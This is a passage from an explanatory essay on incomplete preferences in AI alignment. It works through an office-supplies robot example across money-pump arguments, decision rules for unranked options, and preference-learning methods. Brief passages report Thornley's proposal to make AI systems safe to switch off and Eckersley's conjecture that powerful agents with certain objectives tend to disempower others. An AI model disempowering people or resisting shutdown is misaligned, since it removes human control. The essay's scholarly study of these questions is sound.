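| Incommensurability | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | Nothing, once she has said so |
| Parity | They are on a par, a fourth way of comparing | Nothing, unless she commits herself to one |

If she doesn't know her own tastes, θ has a fixed value and the robot can keep the CIRL model. But repeating the question won't help, because she needs experience with the products. The robot should let her try both, as in the earlier model of a person who is still learning what she likes. If she can rank the batches afterwards, this supports the explanation that she didn't know her tastes, although the trial may also have changed them.

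The philosopher John Broome argues that such cases are vague. Just as there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact number of items at which the even batch becomes better than the staples. On this view, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is an acceptable way of making "better" precise.

If the edge of the unranked range is blurred, then at some number, say sixty-two of each, it is false that the staples are better, but neither true nor false that the even batch is. Broome argues that more can then be said for the even batch, and that this is enough to make it better, which contradicts the case being borderline. He concludes that a range of true incomparability cannot have blurred edges and, since sharp edges are hard to believe in, that the whole range must be vague. Critics reply that an option isn't better just because we can't deny that it is.

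If Broome is right, the robot can still get an answer by pressing her. She might say that the even batch becomes better at forty-five of each, which corresponds to θ = 0.5. But she would be choosing this threshold rather than reporting one she already had, and she could choose another next week without changing her mind. The robot can follow her answer for this order but should not treat it as a discovery about θ.

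For Joseph Raz, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The mark of such a pair is that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other, and a person can reasonably choose either. On this view, once she has said that she cannot rank the batches, the robot has nothing more to learn about how they compare. Raz also thinks that refusing to trade some things is part of valuing them, as when someone will not put a price on a friendship. Office supplies are not like this, but an assistant that kept asking her how much money would make up for losing a friend would have misunderstood her.

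Ruth Chang argues that options in hard cases can still be compared. Twenty-seven paperclips and twenty-seven staples are clearly worse than ninety staples, so the two batches are comparable. Adding one paperclip and one staple hardly seems enough to make them incomparable, and the same holds for each later addition. But in the middle of the range, the small-improvement test shows that neither batch is better and that they are not equally good. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, being on a par. Anyone who thinks that comparability can end at a precise or vague point in the sequence will reject her step-by-step argument.

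If two options are on a par, the robot has the same reason to stop asking for a ranking as it would if they were incommensurable. But Chang also holds that when the reasons on each side do not settle the choice, a person can create a new reason for an option by committing herself to it. A robot that keeps asking the student for a ranking may prompt her to commit herself to the clarinet, and then mistake that commitment for a preference she had all along.

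Her refusal to rank the batches sounds the same in all four cases. It may also be temporary. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* explains that some economic models assume people will eventually be able to decide and will keep their options open until then. In the article's model, people also dislike leaving a comparison unsettled. The robot therefore has some reason to wait and ask again later, but waiting can have drawbacks too.

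### The money pump

Whichever explanation is right, an agent with incomplete preferences seems able to make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the office worker has fifty-one of each item, and a trader offers her ninety staples for them. She cannot rank the two options, so she may accept. The trader then offers fifty of each item for the staples. She cannot rank these options either, so she may accept again. She would then have fifty of each, which she considers worse than what she started with.

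This proves less than it seems to, because nothing compels her to accept either offer. If she stops at the staples, the trader has merely exchanged one batch for another. Gustafsson therefore asks which of her choices was irrational, using these premises:

1. If she knows which offers are coming, it is irrational to end up with fifty of each when she could have kept fifty-one.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
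3. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still available. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact choose later.

By premise 3, her choice to accept fifty of each is not irrational, because the fifty-one are no longer available and the fifty are not worse than the staples. By premise 2, her decision to give up the fifty-one for the staples must then have been irrational. By premise 4, that decision was irrational even if she would have kept the staples. She must therefore decline the staples whenever she knows that the offer of fifty will follow.

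This precaution protects her from the two-step trade but makes her vulnerable to a longer one. Suppose again that she has fifty-one of each and knows that she will receive the following offers, in order, until she accepts one:

| Offer | If she declines | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | She receives the offer of (49, 49) | Accept |
| (49, 49) | She receives the offer of (0, 90) | Either |
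| (0, 90) | She receives the offer of (0, 89) | Accept |
| (0, 89) | She keeps (51, 51) | Either |

The last column comes from reasoning backwards from the last offer. She cannot rank eighty-nine staples against fifty-one of each, so she might accept that offer. Declining ninety staples could therefore leave her with eighty-nine, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to ninety, so under the precaution she accepts the ninety. Declining fifty of each could likewise leave her with forty-nine of each, and otherwise leads to ninety staples, which she does not prefer to fifty of each. She therefore accepts the fifty of each, although she could have kept fifty-one of each by declining every offer.

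Unlike the two-step trade, this series forces her to take the loss at every relevant point. It assumes that she still cannot rank two options after either one is made slightly worse, as is the case here. Gustafsson adds that a trader could repeat such schemes until the loss became ruinous, and he concludes that rational preferences must be complete. His conclusion depends on the precaution, which depends on decision-tree separability.

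### Refusing what is worse than an option passed up

The office worker could avoid both schemes by never accepting a batch that she considers worse than one she has already passed up. After giving up fifty-one of each for the staples, she would refuse the fifty. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, makes this policy precise with a rule for choosing among plans. From the plans that are acceptable now, an agent picks one that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the four-offer scheme, she considers every outcome except fifty-one of each and ninety staples worse than something else on offer, so she ends up with one of those two.

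Petersen proves that agents that follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. One version of the proof covers an agent that makes a new plan at every step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Another version, for an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice, doesn't need this condition. An agent that carries out its original plan also avoids both mistakes, because it never adopts an inferior plan.

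Gustafsson has objected to policies of this kind in replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. He does not dispute that agents could remember what they had passed up, but he argues that when the office worker holds the staples, she has no reason to rule out fifty of each. The fifty-one are no longer available, and caring about them now would be like caring about a sunk cost. He regards the policy as a form of resolute choice, in which people stick to a plan whatever they now prefer, and he argues against resolute choice separately in his book.

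The comparison with resolute choice is not entirely fair to the policy. In the usual cases, a resolute person has to carry out a plan she would now prefer to abandon. The office worker never acts against a preference, because she does not prefer the fifty to the staples. The policy uses her history only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson can reply that if rationality requires her to settle it this way, she must have some reason to do so at the time of the choice, and the policy does not identify one.

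He also points out that she could avoid the schemes just as well by completing her preferences, so avoiding them cannot be the only reason to adopt the policy. This is correct, but for the same reason, avoiding them cannot be the only reason to complete her preferences. The schemes are a reason to prefer completeness over the policy only if decision-tree separability has independent support, so most of the disagreement is about that premise.

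Another way to resist the argument is to reject premise 2. Gustafsson discusses an example by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that exactly matches the office worker's case. At a weight of 0.3, ninety staples are worth 63, so it makes sense to give up fifty-one of each for them. At a weight of 0.7, they are worth 27, so it makes sense to exchange them for fifty of each. Each exchange is reasonable at some weight the worker accepts, but no single weight makes both reasonable. Rabinowicz therefore considers the series irrational but each choice in it acceptable. Gustafsson objects that a requirement on the whole series cannot guide the worker unless it rules out a choice at some particular moment.

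### Whether the policy completes her preferences in practice

Another worry is that an agent may be able to avoid losses only by behaving as if its preferences were complete. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell represent incomplete preferences as two subagents, each of which can veto a trade. According to Petersen, they also argue that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow strategies that are worse by the agents' own standards. The office example can show how this might happen.

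Suppose the office worker has forty of each item, and a coin toss will decide whether she can exchange them for ninety staples or for ninety paperclips. A subagent with a weight of 0.3 vetoes the paperclips and one with a weight of 0.7 vetoes the staples, so she always keeps the forty. But both subagents would do better if they agreed beforehand to accept either offer:

| Plan | Expected value at θ = 0.3 | Expected value at θ = 0.7 |
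|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 40 | 40 |
| Accept either offer | 45 | 45 |
| Accept only staples | 51.5 | 33.5 |
| Accept only paperclips | 33.5 | 51.5 |

Petersen's rule excludes refusing both offers, since accepting either offer is better at every weight. It allows the other three plans. But someone with a single weight θ would also choose one of these plans, accepting only staples if θ were below 4/9, only paperclips if it were above 5/9, and either offer in between. An observer therefore could not tell from the office worker's plan that her preferences were incomplete.

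Wentworth raises this objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen replies that choosing a plan does not show that an agent prefers it, because the agent might choose another if it faced the same decision again. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set out for the water.

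The reply is right about what the agent prefers, but Wentworth is concerned with how it behaves after it has chosen. This matters because Elliott Thornley has proposed giving systems incomplete preferences so that people can switch them off. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make a system safe to switch off, and that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

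Offers the agent did not foresee are harder to handle. If the office worker turns down sixty of each to take ninety staples, the policy then forbids her to trade the staples for fewer than sixty of each. The range of equal batches that she could either accept or refuse shrinks from between 27 and 63 to between 60 and 63. Petersen proves that this narrowing does not occur if no new options appear, and that it never leads the agent to rank every option, however many choices she faces. Her past choices can still settle many of the comparisons that her tastes left open.

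### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement persists because it concerns more than one question. Gustafsson asks whether a rational person may have incomplete preferences. The claim in AI safety, as Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. He points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. Petersen's proofs are strong evidence against the prediction that advanced agents must complete their preferences to avoid losses, since an agent can follow his rule whether or not philosophers consider it rational. The proofs don't show which preferences training will produce.

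*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) criticises the prediction more broadly. A summary by the Global Priorities Institute lists three claims on which the prediction depends: AI systems will avoid exploitation, avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Bales argues that all three are false. The objection to the third matters even if Gustafsson is right, because we can know that an agent's preferences are complete and still know little about what it wants.

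*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) presents an argument about value that uses no sequence of trades and relies on two main principles. The first, negative dominance, is that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The second, a version of the Pareto principle, is that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

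The office example shows how these principles can conflict with incompleteness. Suppose two workers each have the range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7, and the robot scores an outcome by adding their rewards at the same weight. It can use a coin toss in either of two ways:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both | Both get (51, 51) | Both get (0, 91) |
| One of each | Worker 1 gets (50, 50), worker 2 gets (0, 90) | Worker 1 gets (0, 90), worker 2 gets (50, 50) |

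Each worker has better prospects when both get the same batch, because an even chance of (51, 51) or (0, 91) is better than an even chance of (50, 50) or (0, 90). By the Pareto principle, that lottery is therefore better. But neither of its outcomes is better than an outcome of the other lottery. The rewards under "one of each" total 113 at a weight of 0.3 and 77 at 0.7. Two batches of (51, 51) total 102 at either weight, which is less than 113 at 0.3. Two batches of (0, 91) total 127.4 at 0.3 but only 54.6 at 0.7, which is less than 77. By negative dominance, giving both workers the same batch is therefore not better.

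Petersen's rule cannot resolve this conflict, because the robot makes only one choice. A defender of incompleteness has to give up one of the principles, and using the multi-utility representation means giving up negative dominance. Giving both workers the same batch has the higher expected total at every weight, so it ranks higher under the representation even though none of its outcomes is better. This result is odd, and it is a real drawback. Rejecting incompleteness instead would mean insisting that both workers have a ranking they cannot find.

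Both sides of the money-pump debate accept a weaker condition than completeness. Preferences should contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next, the last is at least as good as the first, and at least one of these preferences is strict. Gustafsson's money-pump argument for transitivity uses completeness as a premise, but his argument against such cycles does not. Petersen's results require only this condition. The office worker meets it, because any batch in such a cycle would have to score higher than itself at some weight.

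## Choosing between options that cannot be ranked

A robot has to act even when the person it serves cannot rank her options. Suppose the office worker whose acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.7 needs one batch, and the robot can make ninety staples, ninety paperclips, or forty-three of each. These options are invented, but the reward formula is again the one from the 2016 paper. A batch's regret at a given weight is how much less reward it gives than the best of the three batches at that weight.

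| Batch | At θ = 0.3 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 0.7 | Lowest reward | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 90) | 63 | 45 | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| (43, 43) | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 20 |
| (90, 0) | 27 | 45 | 63 | 27 | 36 |

One option beats another if it has a higher reward at every acceptable weight. The main decision rules give different answers here:

| Rule | What the robot may choose | Result |
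|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option that no other option beats | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best at some acceptable weight | Ninety staples or ninety paperclips |
| Maximin | The option with the highest lowest reward | Forty-three of each |
| Minimax regret | The option with the smallest greatest regret | Forty-three of each |
| Asking | Whatever she picks | Any of the three |

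Neither of the other batches is better than forty-three of each at every weight, since the mixed batch is worth more than the staples when the weight on paperclips is 0.7 and more than the paperclips when it is 0.3. But the mixed batch is never the best of the three, because it is always worth 43 and the better of the other two is always worth at least 45. Asking her settles the order, though her choice may be arbitrary.

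Decision theorists developed most of these rules for people who cannot settle on a single probability. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example with the same structure. One bet pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, a second pays the reverse, and a third option always pays 0.4. The probability of the event could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximin picks the third option, E-admissibility excludes only that option, and maximality allows all three.

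### Prudence or error

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, considers the compromise a mistake. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course and Tony wants to leave at once. Each places a phased withdrawal between these options, but closer in value to his worst option than to his best. No weighted average of their two views ranks the phased withdrawal first, so Levi's rule forbids it. The rule also forbids forty-three of each, because at either end of her range that batch is worth 16 more than the worst batch and 20 less than the best.

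A coin toss makes the objection stronger. If the robot tosses a coin between ninety staples and ninety paperclips, the expected reward is 45 at every weight, which beats the 43 from forty-three of each. When the toss is an option, maximality rules out forty-three of each, and so do maximin (a worst case of 43 against 45) and minimax regret (a maximum regret of 20 against 18). *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives a similar example, in which a random choice between two options beats the one that maximin selects. Maximality and E-admissibility agree if the robot may randomise freely and the set of weights includes its end points.

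At either end of the range, the toss has an even chance of giving her a batch worth only 27. That risk is a reason to prefer forty-three of each only if one rejects von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or denies that the rewards are utilities in their sense, because such utilities already include her attitude to risk.

It is also unclear what the compromise protects her from if her tastes really are a range. Making forty-three of each limits the damage from a bad guess when θ has a true value that the robot doesn't know, but a range has no single correct weight to guess. A defender can answer that every weight in the range is one of her own standards, and that she has a reason to complain about a batch that does badly by any of them.

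Maximin and minimax regret compare rewards across different weights, which requires a common scale that her preferences do not supply. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 alone represent the same preferences as the whole range, and they still do if every reward at 0.7 is tripled. But after the tripling, maximin chooses the staples, whose lowest reward is now 63, and minimax regret chooses the paperclips. Tripling these rewards does not affect maximality or E-admissibility.

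E-admissibility has a different weakness. The options it permits can depend on which weights the designer lists, even when her preferences between batches stay the same. Suppose the middle batch contains fifty of each item instead. This batch is best at weights between 4/9 and 5/9, so the robot may choose it. If the designer lists only the weights 0.3 and 0.7, the batch is best at neither, so the robot may not choose it. Levi avoids this problem by requiring that a person who accepts two probability functions also accept every weighted average of them, and likewise for utilities. He reports that Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish reject this requirement.

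Under some rules, the choice between two options also depends on what else is available. Suppose the robot can make either ninety staples or forty-three each of staples and paperclips. E-admissibility permits both options, while minimax regret chooses the ninety staples, because their greatest regret is 16, compared with 20 for forty-three of each. If the robot can also make ninety paperclips, E-admissibility forbids forty-three of each, but minimax regret chooses it. Levi accepts that what a person may choose depends on the other options available. But this is awkward for a robot that has to explain why adding an option it did not choose changed its decision.

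### Opaque sweetening

Unranked outcomes also cause trouble when the robot doesn't know what it is choosing. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) discusses this problem, called opaque sweetening, and the office example can reproduce it. A supplier puts ninety staples in one box and fifty paperclips and fifty staples in another, then tosses a coin to decide which box goes on the left. She adds one paperclip and one staple to the left box and seals both boxes. The robot must choose one box for the office worker.

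| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1, 91) | (50, 50) |
| Tails | (51, 51) | (0, 90) |

Hare says to take the sweetened box. Before the supplier added anything, both boxes had the same chances of the same contents, so the choice should depend on the extra items. The left box has an expected reward of 57.5 at a weight of 0.3 and 39.5 at 0.7, compared with 56.5 and 38.5 for the right one. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports a principle that also favors the sweetened box. It ranks one lottery above another if, for every possible outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcomes a higher chance.

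The opposing answer is that the robot may take either box. Whether the coin landed heads or tails, the office worker cannot rank the left box against the right. The robot therefore knows that it would find no reason to prefer the left box if it looked inside, so it seems odd that it should have a reason to prefer it without looking.

But looking inside wouldn't give the robot a reason to avoid the left box either, so taking that box never goes against what she would prefer with full information. Repeating the choice also shows that the permissive answer can lead to a worse outcome. Over a hundred rounds with equal numbers of heads and tails, a robot that always takes the left box collects 2,600 paperclips and 7,100 staples, while one that always takes the right box collects 2,500 paperclips and 7,000 staples.

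This favours taking the sweetened box, but it doesn't prove that choosing the other box once is irrational. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can satisfy a small set of constraints that are each plausible on their own, so every theory must give up at least one. A robot that compares expected rewards at every acceptable weight takes the sweetened box. It gives up the principle that it may choose either box as long as she would not rank that box's contents lower once both were open.

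### When permitted choices make a bad plan

A robot can also follow a rule at every step and still serve the person badly. Suppose that in May it can make 90 staples or a mix of 51 staples and 51 paperclips, and in June it can make 90 paperclips or the same mix. If each month is considered separately, maximality and E-admissibility permit either batch.

| Plan | Total | At θ = 0.3 | At θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
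| Staples, then paperclips | (90, 90) | 90 | 90 |
| Staples, then fifty-one of each | (51, 141) | 114 | 78 |
| Fifty-one of each, then paperclips | (141, 51) | 78 | 114 |
| Fifty-one of each, twice | (102, 102) | 102 | 102 |

If the robot makes staples and then paperclips, she ends up with twelve fewer of each item than if it had made fifty-one of each in both months. As in Rabinowicz's example, no single weight supports both choices. Because no trader is offering an exchange that the robot could refuse, it can avoid the loss only by judging whole plans. Petersen's rule from the money-pump debate works if the robot applies it to the two-month totals. After making staples in May, it must make fifty-one of each in June, because the alternative, making paperclips, leads to a worse total than one that was available in May.

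The robot could instead pick one weight between 0.3 and 0.7 at the start and keep it. This is simpler and also rules out the bad plan, but it treats the person as having a θ that she doesn't have.

Maximin makes fifty-one of each in both months, but it fails in another sequence. Suppose the robot can toss a coin for either ninety staples or ninety paperclips, then exchange whichever it gets for forty-three of each. Before the toss, maximin favors a plan to keep the result, because the expected reward is 45 at every weight, compared with 43 for exchanging. After the toss, the batch's lowest reward is 27, so maximin requires the exchange. The robot therefore always ends up with forty-three of each, although its original plan had a higher expected reward at every weight. Schervish and colleagues link such problems to maximin's violation of the independence axiom.

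In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses an office worker's series of choices between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that people with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time. His argument suggests that the link between what people prefer and what they may rationally choose is subtler than theorists usually assume. In the June decision, for example, a good plan allows only one of two totals, even though the worker cannot rank them.

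### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

These rules are useful only if the robot can tell which options are unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed as optimisers cannot do this. Agents with several objectives usually either add up weighted scores or list the Pareto optimal options, those that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

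A self-driving car's planner, for example, combines scores for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, with weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios. The planner can then rank any two routes by their combined scores. Researchers who studied how to allocate donated livers in the United States instead simulated hundreds of policies, identified those on the Pareto frontier and left the choice among them to policymakers.

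The fact that two options are both on the Pareto frontier does not show that they are incomparable either. If the objectives are the numbers of paperclips and staples, ninety staples and twenty-six of each item are both Pareto optimal, but the office worker prefers the ninety staples at every weight in her range. Someone with a single weight of 0.5 finds ninety staples and forty-five of each item equally good, although both are also Pareto optimal.

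Wang also rejects an even split of probability between two actions as a sign of a hard choice, because the agent may be uncertain or the actions may be equally good. Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang does not accept this as evidence either, because Wang doubts that they are weighing real options.

According to Wang, failing to recognise hard choices causes three problems. Developers cannot find the correct weights for an agent's values if no single set is correct. People may not trust an agent that finds every choice easy. An agent that learns from people's choices may treat an arbitrary pick as a preference, as the office robot would if it inferred a weight from a forced answer. The third problem is the clearest. The worry about trust is mostly an intuition about how we judge people, and Wang acknowledges that we have long accepted ordinary software with the same limitation.

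Wang proposes using an ensemble of reward models, each with a different acceptable set of weights. The agent prefers one option to another only if every model scores it higher, and treats differing rankings as a sign of a hard choice. The idea draws on Rabinowicz and fellow philosopher Alan Hájek's analogy between an undecided person and a jury. Wang has not tested the ensemble in a working system. It amounts to a multi-utility representation, and the office robot can implement it with two weights.

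The obstacle is therefore the use of a single ranking, not optimisation itself. An ensemble still has a practical weakness, because reward models also disagree when they have too little data. The robot has to distinguish that kind of disagreement from disagreement that reflects her tastes.

### Who may settle it

An agent that recognises a choice as hard still needs a way to proceed. Wang considers three: the agent can hand the choice to a person, pick arbitrarily, or deliberate until it prefers one option. People can resolve hard choices by rethinking their priorities, but Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in a comparable way, because designers still determine how the agents update them.

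Ruth Chang, whose theory of parity holds that people can settle such choices by committing themselves, thinks the machine should stop and wait for human input. This fits her theory, because a robot seems unable to make a commitment on a person's behalf. Wang objects that stopping is sometimes impractical or dangerous, as when a car has to react at once. Wang also accepts an arbitrary pick between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not in the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother.

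Wang leaves open whether machines should ever resolve hard choices themselves. We may one day want to hold AI agents accountable for such choices, which is hard to do if they pick arbitrarily. But an agent that can change its objectives may change them for the worse, and its decisions will be harder to interpret. Perhaps people should also make some decisions about values themselves, however capable the machine is.

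Another objection applies in an assistance game, where the robot's reward is supposed to be the person's. A robot that develops its own preference for law over the clarinet is no longer acting on the person's preferences. This problem does not arise when the robot tosses a coin to choose between office supplies.

### Eckersley's argument from ethics

Incomplete rankings may be needed even if every individual's preferences are complete. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective that ranks every outcome. His argument starts from results in population ethics, which studies how to compare groups of different sizes and levels of welfare. One theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius uses four plausible conditions. Each compares two populations,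 other things being equal:

1. Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare, A, is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. If two perfectly equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.
3. For any high-welfare population, there is some larger number of low-welfare people such that combining the two groups is no better than having an equal population of the same total size, with welfare only slightly above the low level.
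4. Raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

Together, these conditions produce a cycle. The first implies that A is at least as good as Z, a huge, equal population with very low welfare. The second implies that Z is better than Y, an equal population of the same size with slightly lower welfare. The third implies that, for some choice of that size, Y is at least as good as X, an unequal population that combines a slightly happier version of A with many people who have lower welfare than those in Y. The fourth implies that X is at least as good as A. By transitivity, A would then be better than itself, so no complete and transitive ranking can meet all four conditions.

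A robot could avoid the contradiction by leaving some of these pairs unranked, but Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two unranked. If it left only one, the other three rankings would imply a ranking for that pair by transitivity. The robot could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. In a cycle with n steps, at least one condition must therefore have a probability of violation of 1/n or higher, which is 25 per cent for the four steps here.

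An objective learned from people must still violate one of the theorem's conditions if it is a single complete ranking. When a system cannot rank its options, Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better action. If the system assigns each option a probability of being best, it could act only when the highest probability exceeds the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

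The theorem shows that every complete ranking has an unwelcome consequence, but it doesn't follow that we should reject all of them. Some philosophers accept that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into a machine while people disagree so widely. An incomplete ranking still doesn't satisfy all four conditions, because at least two of them require comparisons that it leaves out. A robot using an incomplete ranking could also go round the cycle by taking steps that are each permitted, unless it judges its plan as a whole.

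Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the office example gives a reason to doubt the second. More steel wire would let the robot make more of both items, which is better whatever the weights, so uncertainty about the weights gives it no reason to leave the wire for someone else.

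### Groups whose members cannot rank everything

With several principals, the robot has to combine preferences that may each be incomplete. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum to this case. They represent each member i by a set of utility functions Uᵢ and the group by another set. They assume that if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too. Given a technical condition, every function in the group's set then has the form

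u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where each weight wᵢ is zero or more, c is a constant, and each uᵢ comes from Uᵢ. Different functions in the group's set can use different weights and different choices from the members' sets.

The result is weaker if the group only has to be indifferent whenever every member is. People with incomplete preferences may be indifferent between very few lotteries, so this condition places little restriction on the group. A function in the group's set can then add one of a member's utility functions and subtract another.

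Even the stronger condition leaves the designer more freedom than Harsanyi's theorem did. Suppose two colleagues each have the range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the robot makes one batch for both. If the designer uses a weight of 0.5 for both colleagues, a split of fifty each is worth 100 in total and ninety staples are worth 90. The group now ranks the split higher, although neither colleague does. The theorem allows this because the colleagues share no ranking of the two options that the group's ranking could contradict.

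A group can also have less complete preferences than its members. Suppose one colleague has a fixed weight of 0.3 and the other a fixed weight of 0.7, but nobody can say how much each colleague should count. If any division of influence between them is acceptable, the group's weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, and the group leaves unranked exactly the same batches as the single office worker did.

The argument for making 43 of each item is stronger here, because making 90 of either would give one colleague a reward of only 27. But a coin toss between staples and paperclips again gives each colleague an expected reward of 45. So if the rewards are utilities, the robot can justify the compromise only by giving weight to how equal the final result is.

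## Learning that options are unranked, and deferring to the human

The robot can apply these rules only if it knows which options a person leaves unranked, and the usual way of collecting preferences does not record this. In a forced choice, the person must pick one of two options and cannot say that she is unable to rank them. Developers generally collect comparisons for training language models this way, so a learner has to infer from the choices alone whether the person had a preference.

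### A fresh weight for every answer

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who judges options by two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂. She cannot rank a pair if each function favours a different option. When she has to answer anyway, she weights the functions by w and 1 − w and picks the option with the higher total. The weight exists only in her head, so she is unlikely to apply it identically every time. The model therefore draws a new w for each answer from a distribution with mean t and a parameter s, where a larger s makes w vary less.

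Let d₁ be the amount by which option x beats option y on ν₁, and d₂ the same amount on ν₂. If s is large, she picks x with a probability of about

Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s,

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The numerator is the advantage of x at her average weight. The denominator is the noise in her answer, which grows with the gap between d₁ and d₂, so she is noisiest where the two functions conflict. If both give x the same advantage, she always picks x.

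The formula also applies to the office worker whose acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, though she was not part of this model. Let ν₁ be her reward at 0.7 and ν₂ her reward at 0.3, with t = 1/2 and s = 25. The weight she puts on paperclips then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

| First batch | Second batch | Average advantage of the first | Gap between d₁ and d₂ | Picks the first |
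|---|---|---|---|---|
| (46, 46) | (45, 45) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| (46, 46) | (0, 90) | 1 | 36 | 61% |
| (50, 50) | (0, 90) | 5 | 36 | 92% |
| (60, 60) | (0, 90) | 15 | 36 | Over 99.9% |

No single utility function with constant noise fits these answers, because with the same average advantage of 1, her choice is certain in one row and nearly a toss-up in another. A robot that asked the same questions many times could notice this. But she also picks sixty of each over ninety staples almost every time, even though she cannot rank them, since the staples are worth 63 at a weight of 0.3. Reversals can therefore point to some unranked pairs, as they may have done in the kidney-allocation data, but consistent answers do not show that she has ranked a pair, because she would never reverse a choice if she always used w = 1/2.

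Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" because it forces such choices. This conclusion is stronger than their model supports, since nobody knows how often annotators face pairs they cannot rank, or whether they then choose in this way. The paper does cite other accounts of forced choice in which a rational person also looks erratic.

### When people may decline

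*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) summarises three studies of people who could defer a choice. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people defer more often as the conflict between the options increases. Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people defer more when the options are similarly attractive. In a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, participants who could defer chose more consistently than participants who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences explained their choices and deferrals better than rational choice did.

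Tversky and Shafir's result is what we would expect if people had several conflicting utilities. Dhar's result also fits a person with one utility function who cannot detect small differences. Benavoli and colleagues describe such a person, who declines to choose whenever two options differ by less than some threshold. She too would look more consistent if she could decline, because she would skip the close pairs on which she makes mistakes. The gain in consistency is therefore weak evidence of incomplete preferences. The better fit is stronger evidence, although a model of rational choice without any noise is easy to outperform.

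A small fee for declining would make the test stricter. Someone who considers two options equally good loses nothing by picking either, so she has no reason to pay to decline.

### Partial rankings with a single reward

Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons commonly treat a declined comparison as an error and discard it, according to Drago and colleagues. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) instead accept partial rankings as data. For each item a person ranked above others, their model gives the probability that she would choose it when offered it alongside everything she ranked below it. They then fit the reward function that makes all these choices together most likely. If the loss falls below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every ranking she gave.

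This lets the method combine comparisons with good and bad demonstrations, and it clearly outperformed existing methods in simulated tasks with little feedback. But it still gives every option a single number, so the learned reward ranks pairs that a person leaves unranked, as the single utility function in Robert Aumann's result does. For the office worker, it places ninety staples above or below fifty of each. Nothing she said determines which, and her refusal to rank them doesn't affect the learned reward.

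### Four possible answers

Drago and colleagues treat the refusal to rank as an answer, in what they call comparison-based reinforcement learning. The learner shows a person two trajectories (sequences of states and actions). She can answer that she prefers the first, prefers the second, finds them equally good or cannot rank them. The reward has d components, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car, and δ lists the difference between the two trajectories on each component.

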